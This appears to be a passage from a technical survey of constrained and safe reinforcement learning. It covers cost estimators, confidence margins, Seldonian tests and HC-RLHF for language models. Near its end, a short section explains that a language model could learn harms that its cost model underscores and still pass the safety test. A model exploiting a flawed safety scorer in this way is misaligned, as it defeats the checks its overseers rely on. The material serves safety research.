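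It is also possible to estimate advantages without a learned critic. Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, use three runs of the policy, each of which stops with probability 1 − γ after every step:

1. The first run supplies a state and an action, namely the last ones it reaches.
2. The second run starts from that state and action, and its total cost estimates Q_C.
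3. The third run starts from the same state with a newly drawn action, and its total cost estimates V_C.

Two runs from the same state can estimate the cost advantage of an action if one starts with that action and the other with an action drawn from the policy. Each run stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, so it reaches step t with probability γ^t, and its undiscounted total cost equals the discounted cost on average. The difference between the two totals is therefore an unbiased estimate of the advantage. But it contains the noise of both runs, and at γ = 0.99 a single estimate for one state takes about 300 steps. The method also needs a simulator that can return to a chosen state.

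### A critic for the probability of staying safe

A critic can also reduce the noise when the constraint limits the probability of any violation during an episode. The plain gradient estimate of Chen and colleagues, SPG-REINFORCE, is

Σ_t S ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

where S is 1 if the whole trajectory is safe and 0 otherwise. Their improved version, SPG-Actor-Critic, replaces S with its expected value at the time of each action:

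Σ_t S_t · P(safe after step t | s_t, a_t) · ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

One estimate weights each action by 1 if the whole episode is safe and by 0 otherwise. Another weights it by S_t times a critic's estimate of the probability that the rest of the episode will be safe, where S_t is 1 if the trajectory has been safe up to step t and 0 otherwise. With an exact critic, both estimates have the same average. For example, if each of ten steps carries a 10% risk of a violation, only 35% of episodes are safe throughout. With the critic, the first action has a weight of 0.35 in every episode, instead of 1 in the safe episodes and 0 in the rest.

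Chen and colleagues prove that the critic reduces the variance of the summed weights. Their proof leaves out the factor ∇log π, so they acknowledge that it is only an intuition that the gradient itself also has lower variance.

They tested both versions on a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below a limit throughout the episode, with a target of 95% safe episodes. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with 200 test episodes each.

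| Method | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on the expected share of unsafe steps | 89.0% |
| SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

SPG-Actor-Critic also varied least between runs, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained policy.

The critic's prediction must depend on the action, because a prediction based only on the current state would act as a baseline and the expected gradient would be zero. In a navigation test, Chen and colleagues used a two-parameter critic that predicts safety from the distance to the nearest obstacle. Such a critic can guide the policy only if it uses the distance after the action. SPG-REINFORCE and SPG-Actor-Critic both approached the 95% target in this test, but the average multiplier settled near 20 with SPG-REINFORCE and near 10 with SPG-Actor-Critic. Two unbiased estimates of the same gradient would normally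 lead to the same multiplier, so either the critic introduced bias or training had not fully converged.

### Importance sampling of violations

Importance sampling collects data with a different policy q, under which violations are more common, and then corrects for the difference. Let I(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The violation probability under the policy π is

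p = Σ_τ P_π(τ) I(τ) = Σ_τ P_q(τ) · [P_π(τ)/P_q(τ)] · I(τ) = E_q[w(τ) I(τ)]

Both P_π(τ) and P_q(τ) contain the same transition probabilities of the environment. These cancel in the ratio, so the weight depends only on the two policies:

w(τ) = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / q(a_t | s_t)

The estimate is the average of w(τ_i) I(τ_i) over N trajectories sampled from q. It is unbiased if q can produce every violating trajectory that π can.

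For example, suppose the robot takes a dangerous shortcut on 1% of its trips and has a collision on 10% of those, so p = 0.001. The sampling policy q takes the shortcut on half its trips, so each shortcut trip has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

| 1,000 trips with | Expected collisions | Weight of each collision | Standard error of p̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the robot's own policy | 1 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| the sampling policy | 50 | 0.02 | 0.00014 |

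Without importance sampling, the robot would need about 53,000 trips for the same accuracy. But importance sampling causes 50 collisions instead of one, which is rarely acceptable outside a simulator. It can also make the reward estimate noisier. A trip on the main route has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so even if every trip earned a reward of 10, the weighted rewards would have a variance of 96.

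Changing the policy makes only the robot's own choices more dangerous. If collisions happen because a pedestrian occasionally steps out, the simulator also has to make that event more frequent, and the importance weight must include the probability of the pedestrian's behavior in the original simulator divided by its probability in the modified one.

The shortcut is a single decision, but most tasks involve hundreds, and the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. Suppose q chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5, while π chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio is 1.2 or 0.8 at every step, and its mean square under q is 1.04. Over H steps, the weight has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.04^H, so its variance is 1.04^H − 1.

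| Steps | Mean square of the weight | Typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

With 1,000 steps, nearly every importance weight is close to zero, and the average depends on trajectories so rare that no realistic batch contains one, so the estimated violation rate is almost always far too low, even though the estimator is unbiased. Clipping large weights reduces the variance but biases the estimate downward.

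### Recursive gradient estimates

One way to keep the weights under control is to reweight only between successive policies, which differ very little. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction*, use this in an algorithm called VR-PDPG. Let ĝ(τ, θ) be the gradient estimate that trajectory τ gives for a policy with parameters θ. At update t, the algorithm collects one trajectory τ_t with the current policy and computes

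d_t = ĝ(τ_t, θ_t) + (1 − α)[d_{t−1} − w ĝ(τ_t, θ_{t−1})]

The weight w corrects for sampling τ_t from the current policy instead of the previous one. Because the same trajectory appears in both ĝ terms, most of its noise cancels, and the difference between them estimates how much the gradient changed. The algorithm adds this change to its previous estimate. At α = 1, it uses only the new trajectory.

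If the policy hardly changes, the variance of d_t settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single-trajectory estimate. For α = 0.1, this is about 5%, the same reduction as averaging 19 trajectories. An ordinary moving average would reduce the variance equally, but it would lag behind a changing policy, whereas the recursive estimate stays unbiased.

VR-PDPG uses the same method to estimate how often the policy visits each state-action pair. It computes the constraint value from these frequencies, so the estimate used to update the multiplier is also less noisy. Storing a frequency for every pair is practical only in small environments, but a problem with an ordinary cost limit would need only a recursive estimate of J_C.

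The noise cancels only if successive policies are close, so VR-PDPG gives every update the same short length η, however large the estimated gradient. Ying and colleagues prove that the weight over H steps is then at most exp(2HMη), where M bounds how strongly the policy's outputs respond to its parameters. In their theory, η shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the planned number of updates, while H grows only as log T. With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 9,500 for 10,000 updates and about 4 for a million, so it is useful only for very long training with very short steps.

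The average loss of reward and the average violation over T updates are both at most of order T^(−1/4), so reaching a tolerance of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance takes 16 times as many samples. With exact gradients, the rate would be T^(−1/3). The bound averages the violation over all the policies in training, so policies with costs below the budget can offset those with costs above it.

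Mondal and Aggarwal later proved a bound of order 1/ε² for ordinary cost limits, the best possible dependence on ε. Their algorithm uses no importance weights and combines the unbiased advantage estimates from separate runs with a faster method for solving each policy update. But VR-PDPG covers a wider class of problems, including constraints on how far a policy's behaviour may depart from an expert's.

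Ying and colleagues tested VR-PDPG on grids of 8 × 8 and 20 × 20 tiles, where the agent had to stay close to a reference path. VR-PDPG learned faster and earned more reward than the version with α = 1. Replacing the recursion with an average over 100 trajectories per update gave only slightly better results than VR-PDPG and used 100 times as much data. Neither test involved rare costs, and the results for the larger grid may overstate the method's performance because they come from the best 12 of 60 combinations of settings.

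### Redistributing the cost of an episode

Sometimes the only safety label says whether the whole episode was safe. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, study fixed datasets in which a monitor stopped each unsafe episode at its first unsafe step. An unsafe episode has a cost of 1 at its last step, and a safe episode has no cost. A critic must learn from these isolated labels which earlier actions led to the danger.

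Their method, Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), first trains a recurrent neural network to predict the total cost of an episode from its states and actions. Let Ĉ_t be the prediction after step t, with Ĉ_0 = 0 before the first step. The new cost of each step is the change in the prediction, and the last step also receives a correction for the remaining error:

c̃_t = Ĉ_t − Ĉ_{t−1}, plus C − Ĉ_T at the last step T

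C is the true cost of the episode. The table shows an unsafe episode with five steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction after the step | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Redistributed cost | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The new costs always sum to C because the intermediate predictions cancel and the correction removes the final error. Each policy's expected cost is therefore unchanged, and J_R − λ(J_C − d) keeps its value for every policy and multiplier. The best policy and the best multiplier also stay the same.

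This equivalence holds however inaccurate the predictions are. It holds even for a network that always predicts zero, because the correction then puts the whole cost back on the last step. The theorem therefore guarantees that redistribution keeps the problem equivalent, but not that it helps. The theorem also applies to undiscounted sums, while the critic in the experiments discounts future costs. At γ = 0.99, moving a cost of 1 from step 50 to step 10 raises its discounted value from 0.61 to 0.90.

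Redistribution keeps each episode's total cost the same, so it does not make the batch average Ĵ_C less noisy. It is meant to make the critic's task easier. With perfect predictions, the redistributed costs after any step would add up to zero on average under the policy that collected the data, so a critic for that policy would only have to learn immediate costs. This no longer holds for a new policy that behaves differently, and the critic then has to learn about delayed costs again. Gelo and colleagues argue that the critic learns more accurately from redistributed costs, but they do not prove it, and they show the learned critics only as heat maps.

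Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical hazard, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each task. All the methods used the same offline learning algorithm. RCI led to a much lower violation rate than training on the original labels or on the output of a hazard classifier, a reduction they describe as roughly fivefold. On the highway task, its return did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained without constraints (p = 0.35), but with five runs the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. RCI was also less sensitive than the other two methods to labels up to 15 steps early or late, and to a dataset in which 20% of the safety labels were wrong.

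For each method, Gelo and colleagues tried several budgets, trained three policies per setting and reported the policy with the fewest violations. This selection makes all the reported violation rates look lower than a typical policy's. The redistributed costs also reflect statistical association, so an action that often occurs in dangerous situations can receive a high cost even if it didn't cause them.

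### TraCeS and unknown cost limits

TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, needs even less information. The learner knows neither the cost function nor the limit, only whether an episode was still acceptable at certain points. A recurrent network assigns each step a factor P_t between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that no violation has occurred so far. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives each step a cost:

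c̃_t = −log P_t

For example, factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97 give a probability of 0.56 and costs of 0.01, 0.02, 0.51 and 0.03, so the third step accounts for most of the total cost. If at least a share D of episodes must be acceptable, the budget for the total cost is −log D, which is 0.105 at D = 0.9.

This budget is stricter than the original requirement because the average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average. If the network gives good episodes a probability of 1 and bad ones 0.01, a bad episode has a cost of 4.6, so the budget allows only 2.3% of episodes to be bad instead of about 10%. A more accurate network makes predictions closer to 0 and 1, which widens the gap between the average of the logarithm and the logarithm of the average unless nearly all episodes are good. Low and colleagues instead expect the gap to shrink during training as the predictions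 vary less.

The experiments compared TraCeS with PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true costs, and with a simple network that learned both a cost for each step and a cost limit from the same kind of labels as TraCeS used. The table shows average reward and cost on four running tasks with a true cost limit of 25.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: reward, cost | Simple network: reward, cost | TraCeS: reward, cost |
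|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,313, 14.4 | 3,097, 20.3 | 2,885, 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008, 2.1 | 2,624, 99.7 | 2,373, 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046, 29.1 | 1,620, 284.2 | 1,611, 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682, 10.3 | 2,491, 16.7 | 2,211, 24.1 |

TraCeS kept its average cost within the limit on all four tasks and on four further navigation tasks. The simple network exceeded the limit on five of the eight, although it earned more reward than TraCeS on the two running tasks where it stayed within the limit. TraCeS used between 2,700 and 5,900 labelled episodes per task, and the simple network used 6,000 or 12,000.

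On all eight tasks, the learner received one of these labels every 20 steps, or 50 for a running episode of 1,000 steps, which is more feedback than a single verdict per episode. The network had also learned from an existing dataset before training began. The results show that TraCeS can recover a usable cost from coarse labels, but they do not measure how much it reduces the variance of the critic or the gradient.

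### When the data contain no unsafe event

All of these estimates fail in a similar way when no episode in the data contains the unsafe event.

| Remedy | Result when every episode looks safe |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The costs and the baseline are zero, and so is the gradient |
| Critic with GAE | A critic trained only on these data predicts no cost |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | The critic predicts certain safety, which leaves a gradient of pure noise |
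| Importance sampling | Every weight multiplies a zero |
| VR-PDPG | The estimate shrinks by a factor of 1 − α with each update |
| RCI | Accurate predictions are zero, so every step has zero cost |
| TraCeS | The network learns factors close to 1, so costs are close to zero |

In online training, two of the remedies can still help when a few consecutive batches contain no events. A critic may still predict the danger based on earlier batches, and VR-PDPG with α = 0.1 keeps about half of its previous cost gradient after seven updates without an event. Neither helps with a fixed dataset that never contained the event, because the policy update then lacks the same information as the cost model that missed the dangerous shortcut.

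If the learner can still collect data, importance sampling is the only one of these methods that can change what the data contain. In the earlier example, 1,000 trips with the robot's own policy have a 37% chance of containing no collisions, while the same number with the sampling policy almost always contain at least one. But the designer has to know that the shortcut is worth sampling. If the sampling policy q never visits the dangerous place, the estimate stays at zero no matter how many trips the robot makes.

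A designer can also define the unsafe event more broadly so that it appears in the data. In Gelo and colleagues' highway task, coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle counts as unsafe, even without a collision. Near misses are more common than collisions, so their rate is easier to estimate. The constraint then limits near misses, and how well it prevents collisions depends on how closely the two are related.

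## Safety margins and tests on held-out data

Better estimators reduce the noise in a sampled cost but never remove it. A designer can allow for what remains by adding a safety margin m to the batch average and requiring

Ĵ_C + m ≤ d

The left-hand side is a 95% upper confidence bound if it falls below the true cost in at most 5% of batches.

### How large the margin has to be

At a collision probability of 0.2, the delivery robot has a true cost of 20, and its cost returns have a standard deviation of 40. If the average of 30 trips follows a normal distribution, it falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the true cost 5% of the time. The margin is then

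m = 1.645σ/√N = 1.645 × 40/√30 ≈ 12.0

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that assumes much less. It requires only independent costs that lie between known limits a and b:

m = (b − a)√(ln(1/δ) / 2N) = 100 × √(ln 20 / 60) ≈ 22.3

Here δ is the permitted probability of error, 0.05. With a budget of 25, the average must be at most 13.0 under the normal margin and at most 2.7 under Hoeffding's. One collision in 30 trips gives an average of 3.3, which exceeds Hoeffding's limit. The table shows how often each rule accepts robots with different true costs.

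| Rule | Most collisions accepted in 30 trips | True cost 10 | True cost 20 | True cost 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 7 | 99% | 76% | 28% |
| Normal margin | 3 | 65% | 12% | 1% |
| Hoeffding margin | 0 | 4% | 0.1% | almost never |

Both margins shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Reducing the normal margin to 1 takes (1.645 × 40)² trips, or about 4,300, and reducing the Hoeffding margin to 1 takes about 15,000.

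### What the smaller margin assumes

The normal margin is smaller because it assumes that the batch average is normally distributed. In practice σ is also unknown, so most algorithms use Student's t bound, which replaces σ with the sample standard deviation and 1.645 with a slightly larger number (1.70 for 30 trips). Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, point out that the normal assumption holds exactly only if the individual values are normal. It is commonly accepted for more than 30 samples, but they give an example with log-normal data in which the distribution of the average is still visibly skewed at 80 samples.

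Thirty trips are too few for the t bound to be reliable for the delivery robot. A sample with few collisions also has a small standard deviation, so the robot can pass with up to four collisions. A robot whose true cost is just over 25 then passes in 9.8% of batches, almost twice the permitted 5%. When costs can take only two values, the exact Clopper-Pearson bound from the binomial distribution lowers the limit to three collisions, and the same robot passes in only 3.7% of batches. Phan and colleagues' bound, which holds for any distribution within known limits, reduces to Clopper-Pearson in this case.

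The direction of the skew also matters. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, simulated 95% lower bounds on the average of a right-skewed distribution, using between 20 and 2,000 samples. A concentration inequality, which like Hoeffding's assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, never failed in 100,000 trials but was far too cautious. The t bound failed less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones. However, they wanted a lower bound on reward, and a constraint needs an upper bound on cost. When costs are right-skewed, a sample that misses the large values has a low average and a low standard deviation, so the t upper bound tends to be too low, which is unsafe. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) reports that the t upper bound is tighter than the paper's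 new bound on right-skewed data but has no guaranteed coverage.

The error can be severe when costs are rare. Suppose a collision costs 2,500 and happens on one trip in fifty, so the true cost is 50 per trip, twice the budget. In 55% of batches of 30 trips there are no collisions, so the sample standard deviation and the t bound are both zero. The table shows how many collision-free trips it takes for each bound to fall within the budget at this collision cost.

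| Bound | Collision-free trips needed |
|---|---|
| Student's t | 2 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 299 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 862 |
| Hoeffding | about 15,000 |

Maurer and Pontil's bound is tighter when the sample variance is low, but it adds a term for costs the sample may have missed. With ordinary costs and small batches, this term makes the bound looser than Hoeffding's. For the robot with a standard deviation of 40, the bound gives a margin of about 50 after 30 trips.

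### Separate data for choosing and testing

A confidence bound is valid only for a policy that the same data did not help to choose, because training favours policies whose sampled cost happens to be low. The Seldonian framework, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, deals with this by placing the requirement on the algorithm instead of on a single policy. If D is the data and a(D) the policy that the algorithm returns, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, require

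P(J_C(a(D)) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe the usual way to meet this requirement:

1. Split the data into a selection set and a test set.
2. Train one candidate policy on the selection set, by any method.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost from the test set.
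4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the budget. Otherwise return "no solution found", which counts as safe and usually means keeping the current policy.

The algorithm can return an unsafe policy only if the true cost is above d while the bound is at most d. The bound is then below the true cost, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds however biased the selection of the candidate is, because the test set did not influence the choice.

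The guarantee limits the chance that a run returns an unsafe policy to 5%. Because some runs return no policy, more than 5% of the returned policies can be unsafe. If training produced only candidates slightly over budget, up to 5% of runs would return a policy, and every one of those policies would violate the constraint.

In a simulator, the test set can be new episodes run with the candidate policy. In a fixed dataset, the episodes come from an older policy, so the test needs importance weights to correct for the difference between the two policies. Phan and colleagues warn that averages of importance-weighted samples can remain skewed with well over 30 samples, so the t bound is least reliable with a fixed dataset.

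Thomas and colleagues used a fixed dataset to adjust insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. Each episode was one day, and the constraint was that a new policy must not increase the prevalence of dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often returned policies that increased it, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm returned no such policy in 200 trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. It could return an improved policy with three to six months of data.

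A robot with a true cost of 20 passes an exact test on 30 trips only 12% of the time, but passes a test on 300 trips about 65% of the time. If the total amount of data is fixed, using more trips for testing leaves fewer for training.

### Why a failed test cannot be repeated

After a failed test, a developer may train another candidate and test again. Suppose each candidate gets 30 fresh test trips and has a true cost just over 25. Each test then has a 3.7% chance of passing an unsafe policy. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one unsafe policy has passed is 53%.

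Fresh data for every test is therefore not enough. Reusing the same test set does not solve the problem either, because the developer learns from each result what works on that set. Later candidates will tend to suit it, so it effectively becomes selection data. Adding test trips until the bound happens to pass has a similar effect, because it gives the same policy many chances to pass.

Dividing δ among all the planned tests restores the guarantee. With 20 tests, each may be wrong 0.25% of the time, so a robot passes only if it has at most one collision in 30 trips. A robot with a true cost of 10 then passes a given test 18% of the time instead of 65%.

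The same correction applies to a list of candidates. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) trains agents to work with unfamiliar partners. Its algorithm takes a finite list of candidates and computes a bound for each one with each possible type of teammate. It then returns the passing candidate with the highest estimated reward. A guarantee for whichever candidate it returns has to limit the chance of an error anywhere on the list.

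### HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues apply the Seldonian procedure to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score highly on a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, also trains a cost model on comparisons of harmfulness. The cost model assigns a cost C(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x, and training maximises reward while using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost at or below zero. Safe RLHF has no margin for sampling error and no test on held-out data.

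HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues' method, has two stages. During training, it replaces the constraint on the average score with a stricter one:

mean score + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n

Here τ is the threshold, B is the batch size, n is the number of held-out prompts, and t_B and t_n come from Student's t distribution at confidence 1 − δ. Chittepu and colleagues inflate the margin because training compares many versions of the model on the same data, and they chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. After training, the model answers the held-out prompts. The algorithm returns the model only if

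mean score + t_n × standard deviation/√n ≤ τ

With δ = 0.1 and 4,000 held-out prompts, a model needs an average score only 0.02 standard deviations below the threshold to pass the test. The training constraint's margin, K, is about 0.5, or 25 times as large, if B counts the 128 responses that the four processors handled at each step. A model that meets the training constraint should therefore pass the test easily.

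Including the standard deviation also adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between a response's score and the average, which discourages unusually harmless responses as well as unusually harmful ones. At K = 0.5, a lower score stops being an advantage once it is more than two standard deviations below the average.

To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using training sets of 1,000 resampled examples, a threshold of 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 models was unsafe on a large held-out dataset. With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, so the result only just supports a rate below 10%, and only if the resampled trials count as independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the training constraint worked but does not measure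 how well the test rejects unsafe models.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. Both methods, run once at each threshold, produced safe models at 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did so at −9 and −12. Safe RLHF might also have met the −9 threshold if it had trained with a slightly lower one, but it provides no way to know in advance how much lower.

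Chittepu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to compare the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts with each result.

| Base model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
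| | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The differences in helpfulness are unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in harmlessness are less certain, because equally good methods would produce differences at least this large roughly 6% and 10% of the time. Surprisingly, HC-RLHF gave more helpful responses even though its constraint on harm is stricter. The constraint may not be the cause, because HC-RLHF's policy updates also use a different gradient method from the standard one.

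### Scores and harm

HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the cost model's average score, not to harm itself. Held-out prompts protect against a lucky sample, but the same cost model scores the responses in both training and the test. If that model gives low costs to some kind of harm, the language model can learn to produce it and still pass, as with the delivery robot whose cost model did not penalize the dangerous shortcut.

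It is also uncertain how the threshold relates to actual harm. HC-RLHF trains the cost model with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that people judge response y₁ more harmful than y₂ depends only on C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂). Adding 5 to every score leaves these differences unchanged, so the comparisons do not determine which score separates harmful responses from harmless ones. Safe RLHF adds terms to the loss that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF omits these terms. A model with an average score below zero therefore meets the numerical limit, but the training data do not determine how that limit relates to actual harm.

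A model can meet a limit on expected cost and still cause rare severe harm, even if the cost model is perfect. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee weakens if users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

### Conformal policy control

A less demanding guarantee limits the expected cost over repeated runs of the whole procedure, without limiting how often a single run exceeds the budget. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, provide one for a designer who has a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π₁ of unknown safety. Their method limits how much more likely π₁ can make any action. With a cap β, the new policy is

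π_β(a | s) ∝ min(π₁(a | s), βπ₀(a | s))

Suppose the delivery robot's safe policy takes the shortcut on 50% of trips and its optimised policy takes it on 95%. The collision probability is again 0.3 with the shortcut and 0.1 without it.

| β | Share of trips with the shortcut | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 23.3 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 25.0 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 26.7 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 29.0 |

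The best cap for a budget of 25 is 0.3, but the algorithm does not know the true costs. It estimates them by reweighting past episodes according to how likely π_β is to produce them. Starting from the smallest β, it raises the cap for as long as

Σ_i w_i G_i + w_max B ≤ d

The weights add up to 1, B is the highest possible cost of an episode, and w_max is the largest weight the next episode could have. The second term treats the next, unseen episode as if it had cost B. If all the weights are equal, 30 trips with k collisions pass when (100k + 100)/31 ≤ 25, which allows up to six collisions. The normal margin allows three and Hoeffding's allows none. For large samples, the adjustment is also smaller than either margin, since it shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N.

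In exchange, errors are more common. A robot with a true cost of 30 passes this check in 16% of batches, compared with 1% under the normal margin. This is consistent with the guarantee if other runs return policies with lower costs. For example, a procedure would satisfy the guarantee if it returned a policy with a cost of 15 in half of all runs and 35 in the other half.

Choosing the most ambitious candidate that appears safe would normally bias its estimated cost. Prinster and colleagues' theorem takes the choice of β into account, but adds a term for how sensitive that choice is to the data:

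expected cost ≤ d + max(d, B − d) × ε

Here ε is the average relative change in β when one past episode replaces another. With d = 25, B = 100 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 28.75, so the theorem does not guarantee a cost below 25 unless β is very stable. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

In a test on medical question answering, Prinster and colleagues used a related method to filter false claims out of a language model's answers. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept the share of false claims at or below the target. It also retained at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test, a method with a high-probability guarantee. Prinster and colleagues attribute the difference to the concentration inequalities that Learn Then Test uses.

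In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modelled on protein design, and infeasible proposals counted as violations. Without a limit on violations, more than 80% of proposals were soon infeasible. Conformal policy control kept the violation rate near its target, and limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no limit.

### Budgets tightened during training

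A designer can also build the margin into the budget from the start. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, replace d with d − κ and solve the stricter problem. For the plain primal-dual update, this means

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d + κ))

The multiplier now falls only if the measured cost is at least κ below the original budget. The batch average is as noisy as before, but the true cost fluctuates around a lower target. In the earlier model of a noisy multiplier, with a step size of 0.01, the robot's true cost had a standard deviation of 2.6 and was over budget about half the time. Setting κ = 4.3 would reduce the time over budget to about 5%.

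How much reward the tighter budget costs depends on the Slater constant ζ, the largest slack that any policy can achieve. Take the best policy for the original budget and replace it with the policy that has slack ζ on a share κ/ζ of episodes. The mixture has a slack of at least κ. If the reward of every policy lies between 0 and 1, the replacement loses at most

κ/ζ

Bai and colleagues prove this bound for κ up to half of ζ. When ζ is small, even a small margin can substantially lower the achievable reward, and a margin above ζ leaves no policy that satisfies the tightened constraint. If the only policies are the two from the earlier example (a reward of 50 at a cost of 20, and 60 at a cost of 40), ζ is 5 for a budget of 25. A margin of 5 lowers the best mixture's reward from 52.5 to 50. A margin of 12, the 95% normal margin for 30 trips, would rule out both policies.

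Bai and colleagues choose κ in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of samples, so the loss of reward shrinks as training continues. They prove that the final policy meets the original constraint and that its reward is close to the best possible. This "zero violation" result holds on average over training runs, so a single run can still end with a policy that violates the constraint. The theorem does not cover the policies used during training, and the proof requires a small environment and a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state.

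Bai and colleagues tested the method on a queue with at most five waiting customers, two constraints and 100,000 samples. On average over 200 runs, the tightened version satisfied both constraints and earned about the same reward as the version with κ = 0. The theorem's formula for κ contains an unspecified constant, which they set to 0.02, making κ about 0.0075. For a new problem, a designer would have to find a suitable constant by trial and error, and the guarantee does not hold if the constant is too small.

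### Is the caution excessive?

The main objection to margins is that they reject good policies. A robot with a true cost of 20 is within the budget of 25, but the normal margin rejects it 88% of the time when the test has 30 trips. A policy trained to pass needs a much lower cost, and near the optimum each unit of margin reduces the reward by about λ*. At λ* = 0.5, the normal margin of 12 would reduce the reward by about 6 units, and Hoeffding's margin of 22 would reduce it by about 11. These losses add up if a designer combines pessimistic critics, a tightened budget and a final test, each with its own allowance for the same uncertainty.

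The safety margin can shrink as data accumulate. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) describes an algorithm that runs a mixture of policies in a new environment and gives the more ambitious policy more weight as its confidence interval narrows. For the delivery robot, suppose a safe policy has a known cost of 10 and an ambitious policy has an estimated cost of 30. With a normal margin, the robot can use the ambitious policy on 44% of trips after 30 measured trips, on 56% after 120 and on 70% after 3,000. If the cost were known exactly, the share would be 75%. This works well in a simulator, which can run 3,000 trips quickly, but a physical robot may never collect enough data to reach the higher shares.

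Prinster and colleagues also reply that safety limits can improve performance. In their sequence experiment, limiting infeasible proposals left more evaluations for useful ones. But an infeasible sequence has no value in that problem, so avoiding it serves both safety and performance. The delivery robot's shortcut, however, earns more reward by accepting a higher risk of collision, so a margin against that risk reduces the reward.

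The consequences of rejecting a policy also depend on the alternative. In the insulin example, "no solution found" means the patient stays on the current treatment, so an overly cautious test delays an improvement but does no new harm. If a designer has no acceptable policy to fall back on, a failed test leaves them without one to use. Conformal policy control has the same limitation, because it needs a safe policy to start from.

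## How many samples a satisfied constraint requires

A safety margin can shrink as data accumulate, so a learner with enough samples can satisfy a constraint while giving up very little reward. The number of samples needed depends heavily on whether the learner may exceed the budget slightly or not at all.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Let J_R* be the highest expected reward of any policy that satisfies the constraint, and let ε be the permitted error. Under relaxed feasibility, the learner has to return a policy π with

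J_R(π) ≥ J_R* − ε and J_C(π) ≤ d + ε

Under strict feasibility, the tolerance applies only to the reward:

J_R(π) ≥ J_R* − ε and J_C(π) ≤ d

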